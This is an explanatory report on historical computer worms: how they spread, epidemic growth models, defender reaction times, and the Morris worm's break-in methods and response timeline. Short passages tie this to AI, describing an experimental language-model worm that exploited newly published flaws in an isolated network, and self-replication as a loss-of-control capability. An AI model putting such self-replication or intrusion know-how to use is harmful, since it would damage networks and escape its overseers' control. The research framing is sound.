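# Computer worms as attackers that cannot learn: Morris, SQL Slammer, Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya

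## What a worm is and what it means that it cannot learn

A computer worm is a program that runs on its own and spreads full working copies of itself to other machines across a network. Each newly infected machine looks for more machines to infect, usually through flaws in ordinary software. The fastest worms spread without anyone opening an attachment or clicking on anything. The word comes from John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), in which "tapeworm" programs pass from one computer to the next. Researchers at Xerox PARC borrowed it for experiments they reported in 1982, in which worms did useful work on many machines at once without breaking into any of them.

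In *The Internet Worm Incident*, the computer scientist Eugene Spafford (1991) distinguishes worms from viruses. A worm "can run independently" and can pass a fully working version of itself to other machines. A virus is code that adds itself to other programs and does nothing until somebody runs one of them.

Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003) point out in *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* that viruses tend to spread more slowly than worms because they wait for a user to do something. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, put the gap in infection rates at many orders of magnitude, while people repair the machines at roughly the same pace in both cases.

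Not everyone accepts the distinction between worms and viruses. Mark Eichin and Jon Rochlis called the 1988 program a virus, using a biological analogy that holds only if the whole Internet counts as the infected body. Spafford replied that computer professionals need terms they can use without a degree in biology. InformIT's *Strategies of Computer Worms* treats worms as a subclass of viruses and reports that antivirus researchers disagree about what counts as a worm. The label matters little, because the pace of the contest between attacker and defender depends on whether the program needs a person's help to spread.

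The five worms in this report differ in how they spread and what they did. The Morris worm, named after its author, Robert T. Morris, appeared in November 1988 on Sun 3 and VAX computers running Berkeley versions of Unix. It broke in by several methods, including password guessing. SQL Slammer, in January 2003, infected machines running two Microsoft database products, and the entire worm fitted into one small network packet (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*). Conficker appeared on Windows machines in October 2008. Every day it computed a new list of Internet addresses where its authors could leave new code. WannaCry, in May 2017, encrypted the files on Windows machines and demanded a ransom, but its code contained a check that let one outsider halt it. NotPetya spread later in 2017 through the same Windows flaw and stands out for its cost, which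 was more than $10 billion worldwide according to a figure cited in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026).

### The vocabulary of an outbreak

In this literature, "host" can mean the program that a virus has joined, but for a worm it means a machine on the network.

An *exploit* is input or code that uses a software flaw to gain access to a machine. The Morris worm, Slammer and Conficker all used buffer overflows. This flaw occurs when a programmer sets aside a fixed amount of memory for incoming data and forgets to check its length. Longer input spills into the neighbouring memory, and if an attacker has carefully composed the excess, the machine can be made to run it as instructions. Weaver and colleagues attributed about half of the major security flaws of the preceding twenty years to buffer overflows and related attacks.

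A *patch* is a change to software that removes a flaw. For an overflow, it may add little more than the missing length check. A worm's *vulnerable population* is the set of machines it can both reach and infect. Patching a machine takes it out of that population but does not remove a worm that has already infected it.

*Scanning* means trying network addresses, in order or at random, to find vulnerable machines. Most attempts fail, but scanning requires no prior knowledge of the network. The Internet of 1988 was so sparse that most random addresses would have led nowhere, so the Morris worm relied mainly on files, stored on each infected machine, that named other machines.

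An *update channel* is the route by which infected machines fetch new code or orders from the worm's authors. The early worm W32/sonic looked for new code on web pages, and *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) reports that defenders quickly countered such channels by having the pages removed. Conficker's daily list of domain names addressed that weakness. A domain name is a readable address that the network translates into a numeric one, and whoever registers the name decides which machine it leads to. Conficker's authors ran the same calculation as the worm, so they needed to register only a few names from each day's list to reach every infected machine that looked up those names.

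Defenders can register domain names too. A *sinkhole* is a server run by defenders that receives traffic infected machines would otherwise send to the attacker. It shows which machines are infected and keeps the attacker from commanding them through that name. The technique was routine well before WannaCry. Marcus Hutchins, the British researcher who writes as MalwareTech, had registered several thousand such domains in a year, according to his *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017).

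A *kill switch* is a condition in a worm's own code that, when met, makes the worm stop. People sometimes confuse it with a sinkhole because a single domain served as both for WannaCry. Most sinkholes leave the worm running on the infected machine and able to spread. WannaCry was unusual because its code tried to contact that domain and quit if the connection succeeded, as Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) explains.

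### Three ways an attack can change

A worm that cannot learn can still vary what it does. Attacks change in three ways, which differ in where the new method comes from.

The simplest is a choice among branches that the author wrote in advance. The Morris worm had three routes for breaking into another machine: a remote-login facility, a flaw in a program that looked up users, and a flaw in the mail system. Once one of them worked, it marked the machine as infected and skipped the rest. It also recorded which machines had proved immune and shuffled its list of targets at random. Its next step therefore depended on what it met, and it had a memory of sorts, but all its methods were written before release. The exploit for the user-lookup flaw worked on VAX computers but only crashed the lookup program on Suns. According to Spafford, somebody could have written the correct code for Suns "in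 a matter of hours", but repeated failures brought the worm no closer to having it. At the University of Pennsylvania, the logs showed 210 attempts over twelve hours, although none of the attacked machines was susceptible.

Author revision is a change that a worm's human authors make after release, through either an update channel or a new version. When defenders began registering Conficker's domain names before its authors could, the authors responded with a variant that drew on a pool of more than 50,000 names a day. According to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), these names fell under 110 top-level domains (endings such as .com), while the first version had used five. The authors had learned from the defenders' response, but between versions the program on any infected machine was as fixed as the Morris worm had been.

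An attacker adapts at run time when it works out, during the attack, a method that nobody gave it beforehand. Skilled human intruders do this routinely. An experimental worm that Guan and colleagues built around a language model and confined to an isolated network also did it. The worm read published advisories during the run and used them to exploit three flaws that had become public only after the model's training ended.

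A rough way to tell the first case from the last is to ask whether a reader with the complete code and unlimited time could have listed every method of attack before release. For all five worms, such a reader could have. While running, the worms only chose among branches already in their code. Conficker's authors also revised it from outside.

WannaCry slightly complicates that last statement, since copies without the kill switch appeared within days of the outbreak. Infosecurity Magazine's *#WannaCry Roars Back After Killing the Kill Switch* quotes Ryan Kalember of the security company Proofpoint, who thought two of them were altered copies of the original, not new builds by its creators. An analyst named Botezatu disagreed in SecurityWeek's *Patched WannaCry Ransomware Has No Kill Switch*, arguing that the same gang ran both versions because the ransoms went to the same Bitcoin wallets.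 The shared wallets are weak evidence, because by his own account the two versions differed by two bytes, and a stranger who changed two bytes to skip the kill switch would have left the wallet addresses unchanged. In a 2019 post that SearchSecurity reproduced, Hutchins blamed amateurs whose edits had broken the ransom component. If he and Kalember are right, people other than its creators revised WannaCry.

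### What defenders can change

Defenders can do all of this, including what the five worms could not. The first of their five main actions is to analyse a captured copy, and most of the others depend on it. Analysts run the worm on an isolated machine and watch it, or they translate its machine code into a form people can read. In 1988, groups at Berkeley and MIT had copies of the Morris worm by the early morning after its release. Because a worm's code is fixed, what analysts learn from one copy holds for every copy of that version.

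Even when a worm's code is fixed, analysts may not be able to tell everything it will do. Staniford and colleagues observe that no general procedure can establish everything an arbitrary program might do, and that an author can easily make a program very hard to read. When they wrote, analysts knew how the 2001 worm Nimda spread, but not what else it might do if given the right trigger.

The other actions are easiest to classify by how they affect the worm's spread. Drawing on the study of disease, Moore and colleagues say that an epidemic depends on how many machines are vulnerable, how long each one stays infectious, and how fast infection passes between them.

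Blocking traffic works on the last of these. A network operator can refuse all traffic from addresses known to be infected, but the list goes out of date with each new infection. The operator can instead refuse any packet that contains a *signature*, a pattern characteristic of the worm. The worm's inability to adapt helps the defender here, because one signature matches every copy unless the worm has been built to vary its own form. Recognising a worm is also much easier than understanding the flaw it uses, so machines could in principle do the blocking without waiting for people. But when Moore and colleagues simulated such systems, they found that an effective one would have to react within minutes and cover nearly all paths across the Internet.

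Patching reduces the number of vulnerable machines. It works as prevention before an outbreak, but it is slow during one because somebody has to write and test the patch and many others have to install it. A patch can also be incomplete. In 1988, staff at Purdue found that machines with a repaired mail program had been reinfected, because the repair closed only one of the worm's ways in.

Cleaning a machine means removing the worm, which stops the machine from infecting others. A machine that has been cleaned but not patched can catch the same worm the next day. Conficker made both cleaning and patching harder by switching off Windows' automatic updates and some of its security software.

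Taking over domains blocks a worm's update channel but, unlike the other defences, usually does not affect its spread. If the worm's authors cannot reach the infected machines, they cannot pass on what they have learned, and the worm has only the branches it was released with. Defenders cannot simply send a cure through the captured channel. Conficker accepted only code that carried a valid cryptographic signature, and presumably only its authors held the key. The effort also grows with the number of domain names. One organisation, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 a day against the early versions of Conficker, at first at its own expense, and Piscitello concluded that the measure does not scale. It would have achieved nothing against Slammer, which had no update channel. CAIDA, a research group that measures Internet traffic, recorded that the worm's only function was to search for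 new machines.

Most of these actions take hours, days or longer, because people have to notice the worm, understand it, agree on a fix and install it. A worm can spread without any such steps. Staniford and colleagues calculated in 2002 that a worm carrying a ready-made list of targets could infect the vulnerable population in tens of seconds, before any human response was possible. The defenders' ability to adapt therefore helps them only late in an attack. How much can a fixed attacker do before they catch up?

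The question interests people who debate AI systems because many models run with *frozen weights*, learned parameters that don't change during use. Their opponents can therefore study them and adjust, as a worm's opponents can, although a model can still respond to what it reads during a task. Self-replication makes the comparison more relevant. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR all identify self-replication as a key capability in scenarios where people lose control of an AI.

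## How fast a worm spreads and how long defenders have: SQL Slammer

On 25 January 2003, SQL Slammer infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Network operators began to block its traffic within about an hour, which was quick by ordinary standards. The filters worked, but by then almost every vulnerable machine was infected. A short equation from epidemiology shows why, and also how soon defenders would have had to respond to make a difference.

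### The growth equation

Suppose that N machines on the Internet are vulnerable to a worm, and that every infected machine tries r addresses a second, picked at random. The addresses that these worms scanned are 32-bit numbers, so there are 2^32 of them, or about 4.3 billion. One attempt has a chance of N / 2^32 of reaching a vulnerable machine. In one second, an infected machine therefore reaches this many:

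b = r × N / 2^32

Some of those machines will already have the worm. If i is the infected share of the vulnerable population, only a fraction 1 − i of the hits produces a new infection. All the infected machines scan at once, so the infected share grows at the rate

di/dt = b · i · (1 − i)

Staniford and colleagues derived this equation for worms in 2002, and Moore and colleagues used it in *Internet Quarantine*. Mathematicians call it the logistic equation. Its solution is an S-shaped curve,

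i(t) = e^(b(t − T)) / (1 + e^(b(t − T)))

where T is the moment at which half the population has the worm. Well before T, hardly any hits go to waste and the number of infected machines grows exponentially, doubling every ln 2 / b (ln 2 is about 0.69). After T, growth slows because most hits land on machines that already have the worm.

The equation assumes that nobody patches or cleans a machine during the outbreak, that all infected machines scan equally fast, and that the network can carry all the traffic they send. The last assumption held for about the first three minutes of Slammer's spread.

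### Slammer and Code Red in numbers

During its early growth, each copy of Slammer sent about 4,000 scans a second on average, and the worm infected about 75,000 machines. That gives

b = 4,000 × 75,000 / 2^32 ≈ 0.07 per second

An infected machine would therefore find a new victim about every 14 seconds, and the number of infected machines would double about every 10 seconds. Starting from one infected machine, the equation gives 66 after one minute, about 4,100 after two and almost 60,000 after three.

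In their first report on the outbreak, Moore and colleagues put the doubling time during the first minute at 8.5 seconds, plus or minus one second. The difference most likely comes from the figure for N. The researchers' monitors recorded 74,856 distinct infected addresses in the first half hour, but errors in the worm's random-number generator kept the monitors from detecting some infected machines, so the true number was higher. With about 88,000 vulnerable machines, the equation would give 8.5 seconds.

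However, the gap may be wider than it looks. The same report estimates that each infected machine infected 7 others a minute, and treats this as equivalent to doubling every 8.5 seconds. Seven a minute is one every 8.6 seconds, but the infected population doubles sooner because each new victim starts infecting others at once. At that rate, the equation gives a doubling time of 5.9 seconds. If the estimate of 7 is right, either there were about 125,000 vulnerable machines or the earliest copies scanned faster than the average.

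Slammer is usually compared with Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001. Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, counted 359,104 infected computers in less than 14 hours, with more than 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak. The published doubling time of 37 minutes seems to rest on the same shortcut. They fitted a growth rate of 1.6 an hour, or one new victim per infected machine every 37.5 minutes, and at that rate the population doubles every 26 minutes.

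| | Code Red, July 2001 | SQL Slammer, January 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Infected machines counted | 359,104 | 74,856 |
| Scans per second per machine | about 11 | about 4,000 |
| Time for one machine to infect another | 37.5 minutes | 8.6 seconds |
| Doubling time at that rate | 26 minutes | 5.9 seconds |
| Published doubling time | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |

On either reckoning Slammer spread about 260 times as fast as Code Red, although it infected far fewer machines.

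Code Red also shows how rough the formula for b can be. With 11 probes a second and 359,000 machines, it gives 3.3 an hour, twice the fitted rate, probably because many of those machines were not online at the same time. When the worm returned in August, Moore and colleagues saw the number of active infections rise at about 8 a.m. local time and fall as people shut down their computers to go home. They suspected that these were office desktops whose users did not know they were running a web server.

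The effect of N on the growth rate is clearer in the two outbreaks. Staniford and colleagues fitted a rate of 1.8 an hour to the July data and 0.7 an hour to the data from 1 August. The worm's code had not changed, so they concluded that the vulnerable population had shrunk to a little under 40 percent of its earlier size.

### Why Slammer did not have to wait

Code Red spread over TCP, the protocol that carries ordinary web connections. A machine using TCP first sends a short opening packet and must wait for the other machine to answer before sending anything substantial. Most random addresses have no machine that will answer, so the sender waits until it times out.

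To get round this, Code Red ran 99 scanning threads, which are strands of a program that work in parallel. Even so, at 11 probes a second, each thread made only one attempt every nine seconds. More threads would have helped only up to a point, because an operating system uses memory for each thread and takes time to switch between them. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, call such a worm latency-limited because it spends nearly all its time waiting.

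Slammer exploited a flaw in a service that accepted UDP packets. UDP has no opening exchange, so the worm could send one packet after another without waiting for replies. The whole worm was 376 bytes long, or 404 with the addressing information that every packet needs, and fit in a single packet. Each packet sent to try an address therefore carried a complete copy of the worm and could infect a vulnerable database server by itself.

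The capacity of the infected machine's connection therefore limited how fast Slammer could send packets. A link of 100 megabits a second can carry just over 30,000 such packets a second. The fastest sender that Moore and colleagues observed reached 26,000 a second.

Slammer was an extreme case of an attacker that cannot learn. It did not wait for replies, so a copy had no information about whether any of its attempts had succeeded. Even if its author had given it other methods to try, it could not have adapted to failure. The Morris worm, by contrast, recorded which machines it had infected and which had resisted. Ignoring replies was an advantage for a worm that needed only one method, because it avoided the delays Code Red had while waiting for them.

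High scan rates also put less common software at risk. Attackers had seen little point in scanning for populations of 20,000 machines or fewer, because so few scans would find a vulnerable machine. By the equation, a worm would take almost three days to spread from one machine to 90 percent of a population of 20,000 at Code Red's scan rate, but only 11 minutes at Slammer's early rate. Moore and colleagues more cautiously estimated that a worm like Slammer could infect 20,000 machines in under an hour.

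### A forecast made five months earlier

Some researchers had foreseen worms like Slammer. In August 2002, Staniford and colleagues published simulations of worms much faster than Code Red. In a simulated population of 300,000 vulnerable machines, raising the scan rate from 10 to 100 a second cut the time to infect nearly all of them to under an hour. If the worm also started with a list of 10,000 likely targets, and its copies avoided scanning the same addresses twice, the time fell to roughly 15 minutes. They called this a Warhol worm, after Andy Warhol's fifteen minutes of fame.

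The list mattered because a worm that spreads exponentially takes most of its time to infect the first small share of machines. In the equation for Slammer, the worm takes just over three minutes to reach 90 percent of its targets, and more than two of those minutes to reach the first 10,000. Staniford and colleagues also described a "flash worm", which would start with a list of nearly all the vulnerable machines and which they thought would spread too fast for any human response.

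Slammer reached Warhol speed without a prepared list of targets or any coordination among its copies. It scanned at random, as Code Red had done, and at first spread forty times as fast as the fastest worm in the simulations. Moore and colleagues, including the three researchers who had made the forecast, described Slammer as the first real demonstration of a high-speed worm. They also warned against assuming that such speed was peculiar to one database flaw or to UDP.

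Staniford and colleagues also described worms that would spread slowly, hidden in the normal traffic between machines, and argued that such a worm could take over more than 10 million computers. Defenders would have far more time to respond, but could use it only once they noticed something was wrong.

### Ten minutes on a Saturday

Slammer began to spread just before 05:30 UTC, Friday evening on the west coast of the United States. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw months earlier. The best record of the first minutes comes from the University of Wisconsin, which kept a block of unused addresses and logged every packet that arrived there. Nobody had any reason to contact those addresses, so the arrivals were a random sample of the worm's scans. The researchers could scale them up to the whole Internet.

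The scan rate followed the logistic curve closely at first. After about three minutes it reached 55 million scans a second and abruptly levelled off. If all 75,000 infected machines had each kept scanning at its early rate, the total would have been 300 million. At that rate, 14,000 machines would have been enough to produce 55 million.

The network had run out of bandwidth. An infected server could usually send packets much faster than its site's outgoing link could carry them, so when a second server at the same site was infected, the two shared a link that was already full. Late infections therefore added little to the total traffic. Some networks failed under the load, which took their infected machines offline.

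A later paper, *Coupled Kermack-McKendrick models for randomly scanning and bandwidth-saturating internet worms*, includes the limited capacity of network links in its growth equations, and the resulting curve matches Slammer's total scan rate. In *Preliminary results using scale-down to explore worm dynamics*, Weaver, Hamadeh and colleagues (2004) used a smaller model of the Internet to try to reproduce the fall in each copy's scan rate.

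Congestion delayed the end of the outbreak but did not change its outcome. With unlimited network capacity, the equation gives a time of a little over three minutes for the worm to infect 90 percent of vulnerable machines. Measurements showed that it reached that level within ten minutes. Even at the reduced rate, the worm scanned any given address about once every 78 seconds on average, so a vulnerable machine was unlikely to stay uninfected for long.

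Slammer's random-number generator also had errors. To pick its next address, the worm multiplied the previous number by one constant, added another, and kept the last 32 bits of the result. With suitable constants, such a generator produces every possible address before it repeats. Slammer's author got the added constant wrong and then used the wrong instruction to clear a storage location, so leftover data altered the constant again. As a result, the addresses fell into separate loops, and each copy of the worm kept repeating the addresses in one loop and never tried the others.

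Despite this, the worm's copies together were about equally likely to scan any address. Each copy took its starting point from the number of milliseconds since its machine had been switched on, so different copies entered different loops, with proportionally more copies in the larger ones. An error in the first version of Code Red limited that worm's spread much more. All its copies started from the same fixed numbers and tried the same addresses in the same order, so they infected few machines. The version that infected 359,000 machines appeared a week later, with that error corrected.

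A monitoring station never detected a copy of Slammer whose loop missed the station's addresses, however long that copy ran. The researchers could estimate the total scan rate well, but they could not count the infected machines minute by minute. Nobody could easily compile a complete list of them either, and that would have hampered any defence that relied on blocking infected addresses.

Although the worm did nothing except spread, its traffic put some of Bank of America's cash machines out of service, along with data-entry terminals for the emergency telephone service in Bellevue, Washington. Airlines also cancelled flights. Most of the trouble came from sites' own infected servers, whose packets filled the outgoing link and cut off every other computer there. Routers and switches also crashed, probably because they had to handle so many packets to so many different destinations.

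### Filters that saved almost no machines

Messages among network operators show how the response began. At 06:32 UTC, about an hour after the outbreak started, a post to the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group warned of what looked like a new worm attacking Microsoft SQL servers on port 1434. (A port number identifies which program on the receiving machine a packet is for.) At 06:59 Richards (2003), in *New worm / port 1434?*, replied that his company had cut off a customer whose traffic had suddenly jumped from its normal 0.25 megabits a second to 70. That is enough to send more than 21,000 copies of Slammer a second.

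Four minutes later, in the same thread, Ashdown (2003) advised everyone to block UDP packets to port 1434 in both directions, adding that "Infected servers are VERY NOISY." Leber (2003), at the network company Hurricane Electric, saw several hundred extra megabits a second on each of several connections and also temporarily blocked the port. Trouble continued on the largest networks. At 09:44, in *MS SQL WORM IS DESTROYING INTERNET BLOCK PORT 1434!*, Herbert (2003) passed on reports that routing was unstable and that one major network had lost most of its links to others for a while.

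Slammer was very easy to filter because every copy sent the same packet to UDP port 1434, which hardly any important Internet traffic used. Operators could stop the worm, and almost nothing else, by blocking all UDP packets to that port. The rule kept working because Slammer had no second method of spreading and no update channel through which its author could add one. Moore and colleagues point out that if the worm had attacked a web server or the system that translates domain names into addresses, the same kind of filter could have done more damage than the worm.

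But the filters protected almost nobody from infection, because the worm had reached nearly all the machines it could infect long before the first filters went up. They relieved the congestion but could not undo an infection. The equation suggests that if operators had been able to filter everywhere after two minutes, they would have kept the number of infected machines to around 4,000, and that one more minute's delay would have added more than 50,000.

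Slammer's scanning traffic at least alerted operators to the attack. If the worm had stopped scanning after ten minutes, it would have left more than 75,000 infected machines dormant and available for later use. Moore and colleagues thought that people would then have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the machines.

### When removal can stop an outbreak

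Defenders can also act on the infected machines themselves, by cleaning them or disconnecting them as Richards's company did. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2003), in *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense*, describe how to add this to the growth equation, using a model that Kermack and McKendrick devised for human epidemics. Let g be the rate at which infected machines drop out, so that the average machine spreads the worm for a time 1/g. Let s be the share of the original population that is still vulnerable and uninfected. Then

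di/dt = b · s · i − g · i

The number of actively infected machines grows only while b · s is greater than g. At the start almost no machines have the worm and s is close to 1, so the outbreak grows if b exceeds g and dies out if it does not. To stop it at that stage, defenders have to remove the average infected machine within 1/b, the average time it takes to infect one other.

That limit is 37.5 minutes for Code Red, with b at 1.6 per hour. For Slammer, it is about 14 seconds on the cautious estimate of b, and less than nine seconds if each machine infected seven others a minute.

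Suppose defenders had disconnected each infected machine after an hour on average, which would have been remarkably fast in either outbreak. In that hour, a machine with Code Red would have infected 1.6 others, and one with Slammer would have infected about 250 at the worm's early rate. To stop the growth, defenders would also have had to patch 38 percent of Code Red's targets in advance, and 99.6 percent of Slammer's.

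Most machines infected with Code Red on 19 July kept scanning until around midnight UTC, when the worm was programmed to stop spreading. Owners patched, restarted or disconnected only a few of them during the day. Restarting a machine cleared Code Red from its memory but left the flaw in place, and so many infected computers were scanning that some machines were reinfected while their owners were installing the patch. The equation treats every machine removed in any of these ways as immune, so it overstates how much removal helps defenders.

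Removal and congestion somewhat affected Code Red's curve. Zou's earlier model with Gong and Towsley, which accounted for countermeasures and overloaded routers, matched the observations better than the plain logistic equation.

### How fast and how widely a defence must act

People cannot disconnect machines within seconds, but the network might be able to do it for them. Moore and colleagues had already examined this possibility in *Internet Quarantine*, using Code Red as their test case. They assumed that a worm detector existed and asked how soon it would have to act and how much of the Internet would have to take part.

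The researchers simulated a worm that scanned 10 addresses a second and could infect 360,000 vulnerable machines. For each setting, they ran at least 100 outbreaks and recorded the share of machines infected after 24 hours, which they assumed was the minimum time specialists would need to produce and distribute a cure. They reported the share that 95 percent of outbreaks stayed below, because averages hide the effect of luck. Without any defence, the average outbreak had infected 55 percent of the machines after four hours, but one that found a few victims early could reach 80 percent in the same time.

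Moore and colleagues compared blocking traffic from infected addresses with content filtering, which looks for the worm's signature. The reaction time covered everything from detecting the infection to activating the block. In the most favourable version, every uninfected machine took part and received each warning immediately.

Address blocking kept infections to 1 percent if the reaction time was under 20 minutes. That limit is 1/b for the simulated worm. Each newly infected machine can scan freely until its address is blocked, so defenders have to block machines before the average one has infected another. With a slower reaction, the worm would eventually reach every vulnerable machine, however long defenders kept blocking addresses.

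Content filtering gave defenders two hours to respond, because a signature also blocks copies from machines nobody has identified yet. Moore and colleagues note that if every copy needed its own signature, content filtering would do no better than address blocking.

Faster worms left defenders much less time. At 100 probes a second, defenders had to react within 3 minutes with address blocking, or 18 minutes with content filtering, to limit infections to 10 percent. At 1,000 probes a second, even content filtering had to begin within 2 minutes.

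Slammer can be placed on this scale because a worm's growth rate depends on its scan rate multiplied by the number of vulnerable machines. Slammer's 75,000 machines, each making 4,000 scans a second, are equivalent to 360,000 machines each making about 830. Defenders would therefore have had roughly two minutes to stop Slammer with ideal content filtering, or 14 seconds with ideal address blocking. Operators actually used crude content filters, which they put in place about an hour after the worm started spreading.

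Moore and colleagues then dropped the assumption that everyone would take part. They used a map of the Internet's networks from the day of the Code Red outbreak and kept the two-hour reaction time. When three quarters of customer networks filtered traffic at their own borders, the worm still infected more than 25 percent of vulnerable machines within a day. Filtering by the largest Internet providers worked far better, because they could also block traffic passing through them between other networks. Just ten providers were on almost 90 percent of the paths between vulnerable machines. Filtering by the top 20 providers limited the worm to a minority of machines, and filtering by the top 40 limited it to less than 5 percent.

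For a worm sending 100 probes a second, though, even the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18 percent, no matter how quickly they reacted. Their filters left about one path in a hundred open. Blocking the other paths cuts the growth rate about a hundredfold, but this worm starts so fast that infections can still double about every two hours, or about twelve times a day. Slammer was in effect eight times faster than this worm.

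Another proposal, from Matthew Williamson, was to slow worms at their source by limiting how quickly every computer contacts machines it has not dealt with before, since normal programs seldom do this at high speed. Moore and colleagues accepted that this could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten if every computer had such a limit. At a tenth of its speed, Slammer would have needed about half an hour to reach 90 percent of its targets. Operators would still have responded too late, but an automatic content filter would have had about twenty minutes to act.

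A new worm has no known signature, so an automatic defence must first react to suspicious behaviour, and detectors of such behaviour raise many false alarms. Administrators were reluctant to let software disconnect healthy machines and leave them offline until somebody could inspect them. Zou and colleagues proposed disconnecting any suspicious machine at once and reconnecting it automatically after a short time, even if nobody had inspected it. If the detector takes five minutes on average to catch an infected machine, and the quarantine lasts ten, about two thirds of infected machines are disconnected at any moment. The worm then spreads more slowly, and each machine infects fewer others before somebody cleans it. But this calculation assumes that the number of infected machines hardly changes during one quarantine period, and Slammer infected most vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

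## Taking the code apart: the Morris worm

The Morris worm took hours to spread, so programmers could capture it, read it and test defences while it was still infecting machines. SQL Slammer, by contrast, reached nearly all its targets before anybody had looked at its code. Within 36 hours of the Morris worm's release on 2 November 1988, a group at MIT had translated the whole program back into readable form. Stopping it was still hard, because it had several ways into a machine and because defenders sent most of their advice over the network it was attacking.

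### Four ways in

The worm usually got in through the mail server, according to a memorandum by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that accompanies the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988). The mail program on Berkeley Unix had a debugging mode that let a tester send it commands in place of a recipient's name. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) reports that several people had told Berkeley this mode was on by default, but that the next release still left it on.

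A second route was the buffer overflow in the user-lookup program, or finger service. The flaw came from an old library function.

The worm also guessed passwords. Unix kept them in scrambled form in a file that every user could read, so the worm scrambled its guesses the same way and looked for matches. This left no trace in the security logs. It tried variations on each user's name first, then 432 words that it carried, then the machine's spelling dictionary of some 24,000 words. Some sites reported that this quickly broke more than half their passwords. Because people tend to reuse passwords, the worm could then log in to other machines where the same person had an account.

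Administrators and users could list trusted machines from which they would accept logins without a password. This trust was often mutual, so the worm read the lists on an infected machine and tried to enter the machines named there.

A patch could remove the mail and finger flaws. The other two routes used features that worked as intended, and closing them meant getting people to choose better passwords or give up the convenience of trust between machines. A machine with a repaired mail program could still be attacked from another machine that it trusted, or by anyone who had guessed a password.

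However, all the routes led to the same next step. The worm sent over 99 lines of source code, compiled them with the victim's own compiler, and used the resulting program to fetch the main program in two versions, one for VAX machines and one for Suns. A defence against this step would work regardless of how the worm got in.

### The response by the clock

Logs at Cornell University show somebody testing the mail attack from 19 October. According to the same logs, the worm was released just before 5:02 pm Eastern time on Wednesday 2 November and had infected a second Cornell machine by 5:04, although some investigators believed that it started from a machine at MIT. By midnight it had reached Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton, Maryland and Utah, among other places. Staff at Berkeley noticed an unusual load on one of their machines soon after the worm got in, and by 11:40 pm they knew about the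 mail attack and the trusted logins.

Keith Bostic of Berkeley sent out the first fix, which disabled the mail program's debugging mode, just before 6 am on Thursday. He also advised people to rename the compiler and the linker, which the worm needed to build itself on a new machine. Renaming them would have blocked every route, including the finger attack, which Berkeley had not yet worked out.

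The mail fix alone did not keep the worm out. At about 6:30 am, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California installed the fix on a VAX, put the machine back on the network, and saw the worm infect it again. Purdue University independently found the same thing at 2:50 pm, and Spafford, who worked there, posted a warning. He complains that Berkeley and MIT had known for more than 12 hours that the patch was not enough. Berkeley had identified a second route the night before, but the MIT account contains no sign that anyone there knew the patch was insufficient. At 10:07 that morning, a member of MIT's Project Athena passed on the mail fix and said he thought the project's machines were safe.

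That evening, Purdue found a simple way to block the worm completely. The worm built its main program in a shared temporary directory, under a fixed name. If an ordinary file already had that name, the worm could use a spare one, but its author had not allowed for a directory. Anyone could protect a machine by creating an empty directory with that name, because the build would then fail. Purdue confirmed this at 9:20 pm after repeated trials. A human intruder would have noticed the failure and chosen another name, but the worm kept compiling itself without success, which still used some processor time.

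MIT finished decompiling the worm at 5 am on Friday 4 November, and Berkeley finished four hours later. By Tuesday 8 November, most machines were back on the Internet and traffic was near normal, although some sites stayed off for more than three weeks. Monitors recorded the last infection attempts in early December.

The two main chronologies disagree on several times:

| Event (Eastern time) | Spafford | Eichin and Rochlis |
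|---|---|---|
| Worm reaches Berkeley | Wed 10:04 pm | Wed 11:00 pm |
| First public warning | Thu 2:38 am | Thu 2:28 am |
| First fix sent out | Thu 5:54 am | Thu 5:58 am |
| Rochester describes the finger attack | Thu 7:37 pm | Thu 7:21 pm |
| Berkeley posts a finger fix | Thu 7:19 pm | Thu 10:18 pm |
| Berkeley's last set of fixes | Fri 5:20 pm | Fri 5:04 pm |

Most of these gaps are small enough to be explained by drifting clocks, which Spafford mentions as a source of error. He also writes in his introduction that Berkeley's first measures were ready by 5 am, nearly an hour before they went out according to his chronology. But California is three hours behind the East Coast, so the three-hour gap over the finger fix probably comes from a Pacific time being treated as Eastern in one of the chronologies. The National Computer Security Center seems to have made a similar mistake with the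 first public warning, which it places at 11:28 pm on Wednesday, exactly three hours before the time in the MIT account.

### Warnings on a network under attack

At 3:34 am on Thursday, before any fix was out, Andy Sudduth of Harvard, whom Morris had phoned, anonymously warned a large mailing list that a virus might be loose and gave three steps to stop it. The steps covered the mail program, the finger service and one of the two remote-login services that the worm used. Nobody else is known to have understood the finger attack at that hour, so this was the best advice available, but hardly anyone saw it in time.

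The message got stuck at a relay machine that was out of service for most of the crisis. It probably took a little over two days to arrive, though the usual account is about a day. The time stamps that Eichin and Rochlis print from the message run from 3:34 am on Thursday to 5:59 am on Saturday, and they recall first reading it on Saturday. They count only 20 hours at the relay and another six before it arrived at MIT, so they seem to have overlooked a change of date.

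Other messages were also delayed. Spafford could not read Bostic's warning at 7:30 am because the worm had overloaded Purdue's machines. He mistook the overload for a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart. He forwarded the warning at 8:18, but his message took almost 13 hours to reach the University of Maryland.

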